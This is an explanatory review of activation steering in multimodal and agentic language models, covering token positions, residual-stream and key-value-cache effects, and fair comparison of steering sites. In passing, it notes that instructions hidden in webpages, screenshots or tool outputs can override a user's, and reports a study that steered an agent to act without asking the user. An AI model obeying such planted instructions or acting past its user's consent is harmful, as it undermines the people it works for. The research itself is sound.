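# Choosing which token positions to steer in multimodal and agentic models

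## What is a token position, and what does it mean to steer one?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the vectors it computes while it runs, without retraining it or rewriting its prompt. Adding a fixed vector to those activations can make the model answer in German, refuse a request, or keep bringing up dogs. A model processes its input and its own output as one long sequence, so whoever applies the vector has to choose where in that sequence to add it. For a chatbot, the choice is mostly between the user's question and the reply. If a model also takes in screenshots, calls external programs and continues from their results, its sequence contains much more varied material.

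### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets out what happens inside a layer. First, attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position's vector separately. Both add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If h(l, t) is the vector at position t as it enters layer l, then, leaving out normalisation:

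h′(l, t) = h(l, t) + attention over positions up to t

h(l+1, t) = h′(l, t) + MLP(h′(l, t))

This running sum is the residual stream. Since every layer adds to it, a vector inserted at one layer carries forward into all later layers. The computation can be pictured as a grid, with token positions running left to right and layers running bottom to top. Information moves up each column through the residual stream and rightward between columns through attention. Steering edits one or more cells.

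Attention uses three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at position t with the key at each position up to t by computing the scaled dot product q·k/√d, where d is the dimension of q and k. It converts these products into weights that sum to one, then uses the weights to add up the values. A mask blocks later positions, so a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* points out.

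That permanence allows a shortcut, which Sebastian Raschka's reference entry *kv cache* illustrates with the prompt "Time flies". In a first pass, called prefill, the model processes both tokens together, stores their keys and values at every layer in the key-value cache, and uses the vector at the last position to score candidates for the next token. If it picks "fast", the next call needs only that token as input, because its query can use the cached keys and values of the other two. The model then generates one token per call, in a stage called decoding. During decoding, it can access information from the prompt only through the cache and the tokens it has already generated. An edit at a prompt position can also reach much later tokens through the cache.

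### How an image comes to occupy positions

A separate network, the vision encoder, turns an image into vectors. It cuts the image into patches, for instance squares of 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each into a list of numbers, and refines the resulting vectors through attention among the patches, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. A projector, which may be a single matrix, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The converted vectors then occupy positions in the sequence. In *GateSPINE* (2026), a system that drafts reports on spinal MRI scans, they replace placeholder vectors in the prompt. Each image token is then a position like any other, with its own residual stream, keys and values. An audio encoder processes sound in a similar way.

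*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, then averages neighbouring patches down to a 16-by-16 grid. The language model therefore receives 256 image tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. The number of image tokens varies in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector merges each 2-by-2 block of patch features into one token, so a larger image takes up more positions.

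The image token over a cat often doesn't represent the cat, because the encoder has already mixed information across patches. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how often the image token that responded most strongly to a concept lay on the matching object. In models built on the small language model Gemma-2-2B, it did so 93% of the time with the encoder DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA and only 20% with CLIP, an encoder trained to match whole images to captions. Steering the tokens over the cat therefore targets the cat fairly precisely in some models and only loosely in others.

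Some models also feed the image in more than once. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which adds further visual features to the same positions at the first three layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry matters by recolouring an object in only one of them. In the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object at the input changed 65–74% of answers about its colour, while recolouring it only in the later features changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the input changed 5% of answers and recolouring in the later features changed 63%. An edit at the input of such a model leaves the later features unchanged, and how much this weakens the edit depends on the model.

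### One agent transcript, labelled

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though the conversation looks like a list of messages. A template inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Tool requests and their results are part of the same sequence. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that the model cannot run a program itself, so it generates a request in a set format. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the result to the sequence under a separate role.

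The table below shows one short task going through that process. The position numbers are illustrative, but the screenshot takes up 256 positions, as it would in Gemma 3.

| Positions | Content | Who supplies it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | System prompt: instructions for an accounts assistant, and a description of a lookup tool | Developer | Written prompt |
| 61–80 | User request: which invoice on this page is overdue? | User | Written prompt |
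| 81–336 | Screenshot of the billing page | User, through the vision encoder | Input modality |
| 337–340 | Control tokens that open the model's turn | Chat template | Written prompt |
| 341–370 | Reasoning: the due date of invoice 118 is cut off, so a lookup is needed | Model | Generated |
| 371–390 | Tool call: fetch the record of invoice 118 | Model | Generated |
| 391–440 | Tool output: the record, including the due date | External program | Tool output |
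| 441–444 | Control tokens that reopen the model's turn | Chat template | Written prompt |
| 445–470 | Answer: invoice 118 is nine days overdue | Model | Generated |

Input-modality positions hold images or sound. Written-prompt positions hold the developer's and user's text, plus the template's control tokens. Generated positions hold the model's own reasoning, tool calls and answers. Tool-output positions are a separate class because they enter the model in a prefill pass, as a prompt does, but a stranger may have written their content. Documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which lets Claude models operate a desktop, warns that instructions on webpages or in images can override the user's.

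The classes can overlap. With Anthropic's tool, the model requests a screenshot and the developer's software returns the image as a tool result, so the screenshot's positions are both image tokens and tool output. It matters that they are image tokens when an edit is meant to change what the model perceives, and that they are tool output when an edit is meant to stop the model from following instructions in the screenshot.

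Agents also blur the line between prompt and response, because the model's reasoning and tool call have become part of the prompt by the time it starts its answer at position 445. The classes therefore depend on who produced the tokens, not on which pass processes them. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session, each of which lengthens the context. If the software keeps the key-value cache between calls, the keys and values that an earlier edit altered stay in place. If it rebuilds the cache from the plain transcript, the edit is lost unless the software applies it again.

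The final prompt position is the last one the model processes before it generates, and the vector there determines the first generated token. An agent has one final prompt position for every call. In the table, it is position 340 for the first call and position 444 for the second. It usually holds a control token rather than text a person wrote, and Akar notes that the number of control tokens differs from model to model.

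The vector at each position predicts the *next* token, so the final prompt position predicts the first token of the response. This can make descriptions of steering ambiguous across papers. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) numbers vectors by the token they predict, so steering "from the first response token onwards" includes the final prompt position. If vectors are instead numbered by the token at their own position, the same phrase excludes it.

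### The steering formula

With that vocabulary, the basic operation fits on one line. At a chosen layer l, and for every position t, software replaces the residual-stream vector as follows:

h(l, t) ← h(l, t) + m(t) · α · v

Here v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and m(t) is 1 at the positions to steer and 0 at all others. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) defines the formula only for generated tokens, but the same formula also works if m includes prompt positions.

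Choosing where to steer then means choosing m. For the first call in the table, prompt-only steering sets m to 1 at some or all of positions 1–340 and to 0 from 341 on. Full-sequence steering sets it to 1 everywhere. Steering only the screenshot sets it to 1 at positions 81–336, and the narrowest common choice sets it to 1 only at position 340. The budget is the share of generated tokens with m = 1, which Eshraghi and colleagues hold equal when they compare methods. According to Akar, two early methods chose m differently. Activation Addition adds its vector at a single position, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds it at every position during generation.

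m(t) can also take values other than 0 and 1. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an ordinary written instruction as a kind of steering, since adding the instruction to the prompt also moves the activations at later positions. It moves them strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others, so the method lets the steering strength vary by position, with values of m(t) between 0 and 1 or outside that range.

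### Where the direction comes from

The most common way to compute v is to take a difference of means. Researchers run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on matched examples that don't, record the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position in each, average the vectors in each set, and subtract the second average from the first. To get an "answer in German" vector, Akar paired German questions and responses with their English counterparts and recorded the vector at the second-to-last token of each.

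The main alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature has a direction, and that direction can serve as v. Eshraghi and colleagues combine several. For each feature i they compute

Δᵢ = average activity of feature i on text with the behaviour − its average activity on neutral text

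and then take the features with the largest Δᵢ, add up their directions and scale the sum to length one. They expect such a vector to be less tangled up with unrelated attributes than a plain difference of means. Akar is unconvinced, and writes that steering with sparse autoencoders has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

Steering one concept will probably affect some others, whichever token positions are steered. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Steering along one of them then changes the others it overlaps with.

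The position where one *reads* activations to build v need not be the position where one *adds* v, and only the second enters m. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the two positions separate symbols, though its main tests use the same position, just before the answer, for both. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) added every vector during generation only and found that the last token of the prompt was, on average, the best place to read from.

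The layer and the strength are also separate choices. *TopoSteer* (2026) treats finding a good layer as a separate problem from building the vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that the typical size of the residual stream varies with depth and between models, so the same strength α can be a small push at one layer and a large one at another. Its remedy is to report, alongside α, the size of the added vector relative to the typical residual-stream vector at that layer.

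## How does an edit at one position affect the tokens that follow?

Suppose a single edit adds αv to the vector at position t as it enters layer l. The layer multiplies this vector by two matrices, W_K and W_V, to compute the key and value at that position. Ignoring normalisation, the edit shifts the key by α·W_K v and the value by α·W_V v. The new key changes how much weight later positions give to position t, and the new value changes what information they take from it.

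Each later position adds what it has read to its own residual stream. Its own keys and values therefore change too, from layer l+1 upward, and positions still further along read those. The edited vector meanwhile continues up its own column and produces changed keys and values at every higher layer. (Many papers edit the vector *leaving* a layer, in which case the first changed keys appear one layer up.)

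An edit affects higher layers at the same position and at later positions. The attention mask stops it from affecting earlier positions, so an edit to the user's question can't alter the image tokens of a screenshot that came before it, however strong the edit is. The edit can affect lower layers only if it leads the model to pick a different token, which can then change the activations at every layer at that token's position.

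*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes a variant that adds vectors directly to the stored keys and values at one position after prefill has finished. This leaves the residual stream at that position unchanged, so the edit doesn't carry up through the layers there and affects only later tokens.

### The route to the answer

Through much of the network, an edit's effect depends on the added vector still being present. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed from it. If those layers had already converted the edit into another representation, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at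 around blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama.

An edit at an early position also has to reach the final position by the model's last layer. *MicroLens* (2026) found a sharp cutoff in a task where the model reads a city's name, such as Dallas, and works out the capital of its state. Copying a replacement vector into the city's position changed the answer only at layer 24 or below, while copying one into the last token's position changed it only from layer 25 onward.

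An edit at one position often affects later tokens indirectly, through the tokens in between. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how evidence in an image reaches a model's safety verdict by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring how much of the difference between paired images survived. At least 92% survived when the final token could not attend to any image token, but only 24–56% survived when the text after the image could not attend to the image tokens. The evidence passed from the image into that text, and from there to the final token. The route depends on the task, as the paper contrasts this result with object identity, where the direct link does matter.

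Information from a question can also reach the answer through the tokens in between. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the answer position from attending to the question, and accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because punctuation and other tokens after the question had copied its content. Editing those in-between tokens can therefore change the information that reaches the answer from an image or a question, even if the image and question tokens are not edited.

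### Two edits that can't work

Editing an image token's vector after the last layer has no effect on any answer token, however strong the edit. The model scores the next token from the vector at the final position alone, and other positions influence that vector only through attention. No attention follows the last layer, and the cached keys and values that later tokens attend to were computed from vectors at earlier points in the network, which the edit doesn't change.

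Real models come close to this limit several layers earlier. When *VisiPruner* (2025) discarded all image tokens from layer 26 onward in a 32-layer model, the score on GQA, a set of questions about images, went from 61.95 to 61.91. How early a model gets close to the limit depends on the kind of answer. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed the image tokens beyond a chosen layer in models from three families. Single-token answers tolerated early removal fairly well, but captions came close to their normal quality only if the image tokens stayed until late layers. A caption takes many decoding steps, and the model can attend to the image tokens again at each one. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that access to the image tokens matters less as generation proceeds, presumably because the text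 generated so far already contains much of the information the model needs.

Results from removing tokens may not carry over to steering, though. Late layers may normally give image tokens little weight, but a strong edit to the tokens' keys could raise it. In *VisiPruner*, leaving image tokens out of layer 26 and letting the layers above process them again lowered the GQA score further, to 61.40, which hints that late image tokens can still do harm.

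An edit made only during decoding can't change the first answer token, because the final prompt position, such as position 340 in the invoice transcript, has already determined that token by the end of prefill.

If an evaluation takes the "yes" or "no" from the first generated token, as it can on image benchmarks, steering only during decoding gives exactly the same scores as no steering, whatever the vector, layer or strength. If the scores differ, either the software also edited the final prompt position, which some papers count as part of the response, or the model wrote something before its answer.

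In longer answers, an edit applied only during decoding can still affect the second token onward, but it may miss the point where steering is most useful. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct school mathematics problems. Without steering, the most likely first tokens were answer-like, such as "$" or "16", but with steering the most likely was "Let", a common start to a worked solution. Steering with a single feature lost most of its effect if it began after the first decoding step, while the effect of steering with ten features faded more gradually.

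*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found a similar pattern in an agent. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards acting without asking the user, and counted its tool calls other than questions to the user in 50 scenarios. At the same strength, steering all positions raised the count by 1.01 standard deviations, steering only the prompt raised it by 0.61, and steering only during decoding raised it by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yap concludes that prefill determines whether the model asks or acts. The first-token argument isn't enough to support this conclusion, because a tool call runs to many tokens and decoding-only steering was active for nearly all of them. Three-quarters of this model's layers also replace standard attention with a recurrent state, a running summary that each token updates, so the result may not hold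 for ordinary transformers.

### When steering one token equals adding another

An instruction in the prompt also affects later tokens through attention. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) worked out when editing an existing token can reproduce the effect of adding one.

Their analysis starts with one attention head. Let q be the query at the position doing the reading. Position j has weight a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d), and the head outputs the weighted average Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j. Now compare two runs. In one, a prompt token p follows the last input token n. In the other, p is absent and software adds a vector r to token n. The outputs agree if the steered token contributes as much as n and p did together:

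a′_n = a_n + a_p

v′_n = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

Suppose a_n is 3 and a_p is 1. The edit then has to move the value of token n a quarter of the way towards the value of p. It also has to increase the scaled dot product by ln(4/3), about 0.29, to raise the weight from 3 to 4.

A single vector must do both jobs, so Zhu and Zhu build it from two parts:

r = (a_p / (a_n + a_p)) · (h_p − h_n) + c·z

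The first part sets the value. W_V maps the direction z to zero, so adding any amount of z doesn't change the value, and we can choose c to bring the attention weight to its target as long as q·W_K z is not zero. This condition is mild for one head, because W_V typically compresses thousands of dimensions into about a hundred and so maps many directions to zero.

However, the theorem assumes that both runs have the same query and the same context vectors before the edit, and its proof leaves out positional encoding and normalisation. It covers only one layer, whereas in a real forward pass an edit in a lower layer changes the queries and context vectors in the layers above it. All the heads in a layer must also share the same r, and there may be no r that suits all of them.

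The construction also fits r to one query, but each new token has its own query. The match still holds for a new query if its difference from the original is perpendicular to both k_p − k_n and W_K r. The query's component along the first direction determines the relative weights of the two original tokens, and its component along the second determines the boost from steering. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, the query can therefore vary in 126 or 127 dimensions without breaking the match. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of queries that preserve the match.

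Lengthening the prompt or applying the same steering vector at more positions makes the match harder to keep, because the relative weights of all the tokens involved must stay fixed. With four prompt tokens and four steered tokens, up to seven differences between keys matter, plus one direction for the steering itself, so the query may have to avoid eight directions instead of two.

Zhu and Zhu tested this account on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, with positional encoding and normalisation restored. The set of safe query changes shrank as either number of tokens rose, and the errors tended to grow. They also compared their constructed vector with an ordinary difference-of-means vector for safety. The two vectors pointed partly in the same direction at the layers they tested. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors meet the theorem's conditions.

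### Trading positions for strength

Zhu and Zhu also ask how strong an edit at one position must be to replace a weaker edit at many. Their rule is:

β = α × (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

Here α is the original strength and β is the matching strength at the single position. Suppose α = 0.1, the steered positions together receive 0.20 of the attention, and the chosen position receives 0.04. Then β = 0.1 × 0.20 / 0.04 = 0.5. If the attention weights stay fixed, the original edit adds 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 units of W_V v to the head's output, and the single-position edit adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. If all k positions receive equal attention, β = kα.

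In practice, the edit also changes attention, because it changes keys as well as values. The bound on the error is proportional to |q·W_K v|/√d, the size of the score change from adding v once. If adding v once raises the score by 1, the single edit increases its position's share of attention from 0.04 to about 0.064 and contributes 0.032 units. The spread-out edit increases its positions' combined share from 0.20 to about 0.216 and contributes 0.022 units, so the single edit contributes almost 50% more. If v doesn't affect the score, the two edits contribute exactly the same amount.

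Zhu and Zhu used OLMo 3 7B to compare steering 128 positions at strength 0.1 with steering one position at various strengths. The rule did reasonably well, since the single-position strength it predicted gave the smallest average difference in attention output of those they tried.

Matching attention output does not ensure matching behaviour. Steering a generated position directly changes the vector that scores the next token, without any attention in between, while a single edit in the prompt has no such direct effect. The match also holds for only one query. If a later token gives the chosen position 0.01 of its attention instead of 0.04, while the total stays at 0.20, a match would require an edit of strength 2, but the cache still holds the one of strength 0.5.

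A close match may not be desirable, since it could reproduce the damage that full-sequence steering does to a model's other abilities. Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, steers only a short span starting at the final prompt position. They chose its strengths by testing behaviour instead of using the formula.

### Stored representations and generated text

A brief edit can influence text that the model writes long after the edit ends. The changed keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them. The edit may also change the words the model writes, which then remain in the context as ordinary text. If steering the final prompt position makes a reply open with "Sorry", the refusal that follows could come from the cached changes or from the word itself. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

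In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had a model write short passages about two meaningless places, with names like Zone K7 and Zone M2, visiting each six times. During the turns about one zone, they added a vector for positive or negative feeling. They then switched the steering off and had the model choose which zone to continue in.

Berg and Kaiser measured the log-odds of choosing the steered zone with the original cache and again with a cache rebuilt from the same transcript without steering. With the rebuilt cache, only the words can carry an effect, so any further difference under the original cache comes from the stored representations. In OLMo-2-32B, both effects grew with steering strength.

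Since steering had shaped those words, a second experiment had the model write every passage unsteered. Software added the vector only while the model reprocessed one zone's turns to build the cache. In one example session, the log-odds in favour of the steered zone were 1.78 with the plain cache and 3.53 with the steered one, an almost sixfold increase in the odds with every visible token identical. The model still named the same zone both times. The stored effect was robust in five of seven models, all but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B.

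Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also isolated the effect of the cache. They added a vector for a concept, such as death or music, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed a fixed first turn. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with the injection and 0.8% without it. Without the document, the injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. An edit stored in the cache can therefore have almost no visible effect until a later prompt draws on it.

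In another setting, edits had little effect through the cache. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, so that the model would continue its solution instead of stopping to double-check. To test the cache's role, Vitenko ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits, keeping the text the same, and compared each token's probability in the two runs. For tokens immediately after a steered break, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. For all other tokens, which the edits could reach only through the cache, it was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Nearly all of the lasting effect must therefore have come through the text, as the edits changed how paragraphs opened and each opening shaped the rest of its paragraph.

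The results probably differ because the experiments steered and measured different things. Berg and Kaiser steered whole turns, then asked the model to choose between zones when the visible text did little to determine the choice. Vitenko steered isolated tokens and measured every word of a mathematical argument, where the preceding text usually leaves few plausible alternatives. Control questions from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their injections shifted answers by less than 0.2 percentage points on clear factual questions, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong.

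When an agent's software rebuilds the cache between calls, it unintentionally removes every effect of the edit except those carried by the text, which includes any tool call the steered model has already made. Berg and Kaiser removed the same effects deliberately.

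## What makes a comparison between positions fair?

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector to every prompt token at strength 5, then adds it to the last prompt token alone at the same strength, and only the first edit changes the model's answers. The last prompt token could still be the better place to steer, because a stronger edit there might change the answers without degrading the model's output.

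### The same strength is not the same dose

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly models can be steered at different positions before their outputs become corrupted. They took 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics and built a difference-of-means vector for each, always from activations at the last prompt token. They added the vectors at four sets of positions in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat while the models answered general questions in at most 32 tokens. A larger language model labelled each output as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted, and a human annotator agreed with 94% of a sample of 102 labels. The maximum strength for each set of positions was the smallest at which most outputs became corrupted.

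| Steered positions | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Strength here multiplies the raw difference-of-means vector, not one scaled to length one.

Each choice of position has its own strength limit. At a shared strength of 3, Gemma would be at its limit when every token is steered, but at only 6% of the limit for steering the last prompt token. At a strength of 50, it would be at the limit for the last prompt token and at ten times the limit for the whole prompt. The choice of shared strength can therefore determine which position performs best.

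The number of steered positions explains only part of this pattern, since up to 32 output tokens have the same limit as a single prompt token. The limits also don't simply add up, because steering both the prompt and the output tokens at a strength of 3 corrupts most of Gemma's outputs, even though 3 is 60% of its limit for the prompt and 6% of its limit for output tokens. Perhaps output tokens tolerate less steering when they read from a heavily edited prompt. The limits are round numbers, and each one covers both of the layers tested in that model, so small differences between them mean little.

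A low limit doesn't make a position worse, as long as the concept appears well before the corruption does. Gao and colleagues used the limits to set the range of strengths for each set of positions, and did not rank the positions. Within each range, they gradually removed the part of the vector that was perpendicular to the change each test question needed. They report that this delayed both the concept and the corruption for all four sets of positions. More control therefore meant less stability in every set, but the strengths at which this happened differed by more than a factor of ten.

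Activations also differ in length between positions, as they do between layers, so the same steering strength has a larger effect on shorter activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) splits the effect of an added vector into a change of direction and a change of length. If an activation has length r and is perpendicular to the steering vector, adding a vector of length α turns it by arctan(α/r) and multiplies its length by √(1 + α²/r²). With α = 10, an activation of length 10 turns by 45° and grows by 41%. An activation of length 100 turns by less than 6° and grows by 0.5%. The turn probably matters more for the concept, because in seven language models, simple classifiers recognised concepts such as positive sentiment about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation, but did little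 better than chance from its length.

This matters most for images. *LatentLens* (2026) measured activations in nine pairings of a language model with a vision encoder and reports that the vectors at image tokens were longer than those at text tokens in all of them, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In every model that *The Unseen Bias* (2025) analysed, a substantial gap remained after the projector, which could in principle have removed it. The same edit can therefore overwhelm the text tokens of a question and be negligible at the image tokens of a screenshot. Activation length also differs between text positions. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activations at the first prompt token have an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models, while those at generated tokens vary less in length in most instruction-tuned models.

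One remedy is to scale each edit to the activation it changes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · v

where v has length one and ‖h‖ is the length of h. With α = 0.5, every activation perpendicular to v turns by about 27°, whatever its length. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, instead scale by the average length over the steered positions, which turns the shorter activations in the set more than the longer ones.

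Turning activations by the same amount can still damage the model to different degrees. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept and then made them 20% longer, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. No scaling rule accounts for how many positions an edit covers or how strongly later tokens attend to them. Relative strength is a better unit than raw strength, but researchers still have to tune it separately for each position.

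### Where a direction is measured and where it is applied

A steering direction partly reflects the token position where it was measured, so a test meant to find the best position to apply it can end up showing the effect of where it was measured instead.

Ye and colleagues ran tests that varied only the measurement. Directions from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time, averaged over three models, while directions averaged over the tokens of an answer displaying the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time. Their explanation is that the last prompt token represents what the model is about to do, while most answer tokens represent what it has already done.

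Ye and colleagues note that the earlier *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) reached a different conclusion, though from a small set of personality traits. The choice of behaviours may explain the disagreement. An answer in a sycophantic or angry style contains many positions where the model is about to continue in that style, so averaging over them could capture a useful direction. In Ye and colleagues' data, averaging over both the prompt and its answer succeeded 42.6% of the time, and in Qwen2.5-7B it slightly beat the last prompt token. When they removed the part of these averaged vectors that matched a direction measured just before the behaviour, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

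Small shifts in the measurement position can also matter. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), mood vectors worked about 73% of the time when measured at the control token that opens a turn's header, and 99% when measured at the token that closes it.

However, a larger effect isn't always better. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used multiple-choice questions about whether an action was taboo, normal or expected, and added every vector just before the answer. Vectors measured at that point shifted the answer probabilities by 0.218. Vectors measured earlier, before the model had seen the question and its options, shifted them by only 0.004, a fall of 98.3%. Matching the vectors' lengths did not restore the effect, and neither did applying the earlier vectors where they had been measured.

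The apparent advantage of measuring late was largely a preference for a letter. When the researchers built the vector with "expected" as option C and then moved "expected" to A, the vector still mostly pushed the model towards C. A comparison of positions that never reshuffles its answer options could easily favour the position that best encodes the options' labels.

A direction measured on one kind of token can also steer a model when added at another. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured emotion vectors in three models, once from the words of stories and once from images. They added each kind of vector at the image tokens of photographs of faces, scaling its strength to the average activation length at the layer. The text vectors changed the model's reading of the faces about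 as much as the image vectors did, even though the two vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.31, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A low similarity between two directions is therefore poor evidence that one can't replace the other.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that steering vectors transfer in both directions between text and image generation in models that do both. Earlier work on such models found that text vectors transferred well to image generation but image vectors transferred poorly to text, so the result may depend on the model or on how researchers build the vectors.

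Lee and colleagues varied only the token positions where they applied a steering direction. They had connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with no vision of its own, and tried to make it call a dog a cat. Adding a "cat" direction at the image tokens over the dog pushed the score for "cat" above the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases (12 images, each steered at two layers). Adding the same direction at the question's text tokens, at the same layer and relative strength, never pushed "cat" above "dog".

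Lee and colleagues conclude that the edit acts on what the model perceives and not on the text. The difference between image and text tokens was large, but the test favoured the image tokens. The researchers found the direction by measuring how activations affected the score for "cat" while the model processed 23 images. They did not find a separate direction for the text tokens or search separately for a strength to use there. The result at the image tokens also depended on the direction. An ordinary difference-of-means vector, added at the same image tokens at the same strength, changed at most one case in 24. If Lee and colleagues had tried only that vector, image tokens would have looked almost as unresponsive as text tokens.

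### Other ways to get a misleading winner

Full-sequence steering edits more tokens as the answer gets longer, while steering only the last prompt token always edits one. If full-sequence steering performs better, the reason may be the number of edits rather than their location. Researchers can fix the number of steered tokens, as matched-budget tests do, or at least report it.

Tuning each position separately solves the problem of unequal doses, but it can favour whichever position gets the finer search or the most combinations of layer and strength, because that position has more chances to score well by luck. Ye and colleagues report the best score from a large grid and acknowledge that it may overstate what a preselected setting would achieve. When they chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, the last prompt token still beat averaging over answers. Comparisons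 can also be unfair when training optimises a vector for particular positions, since its failure elsewhere may only show that it doesn't suit the other positions.

Scoring a fixed text instead of letting the model write can also distort a comparison. In teacher forcing, software feeds the model a prepared answer token by token and records the probability of each next token. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) does this with and without the image to estimate how much each token of a reference answer depends on the image. Because the words are identical in both runs, the measurement at each position is clean, but it misses any effect that an edit has by changing a word and thereby everything after it. That can be most of the effect, as in Vitenko's experiment with paragraph breaks, so teacher forcing may undervalue edits to generated tokens.

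Multiple-choice scores can similarly fail to reflect how a model behaves when it writes its own answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* applied published vectors to two Llama-2 models and compared both kinds of test. A refusal vector strongly raised the score of the refusing option but didn't make the models refuse more in written answers. A sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in written answers but not in multiple choice.

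Finally, some scores measure only whether the output relates to the concept. Under such a lenient score, the best position is often just the one where the researcher steered most strongly. In Gao and colleagues' labelling scheme, an output counts as successful if it relates to the target concept, even if it doesn't answer the question. AxBench, a benchmark that *Steer Like the LLM* uses, rates concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2 each and takes their harmonic mean. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores 2, 2 and 0, which gives a harmonic mean of 0, compared with an ordinary average of 1.33.

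### A sound design

To compare the invoice transcript's 256 screenshot tokens with its final prompt position, the researcher fixes one layer and one direction, then raises the strength separately at each site, from no visible effect until most outputs are corrupted. Since the direction may work better at the site where it was measured, the researcher repeats the test with a direction measured at the other site, which gives four combinations of measurement and application. Adding random vectors of the same length at the same positions shows how much of the change comes from disturbance alone.

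Steering every position at the same layer keeps the comparison simple, but the choice of layer can favour one position, as the sharp cutoff in the task about cities and state capitals showed. Repeating the whole comparison at several layers reduces this risk.

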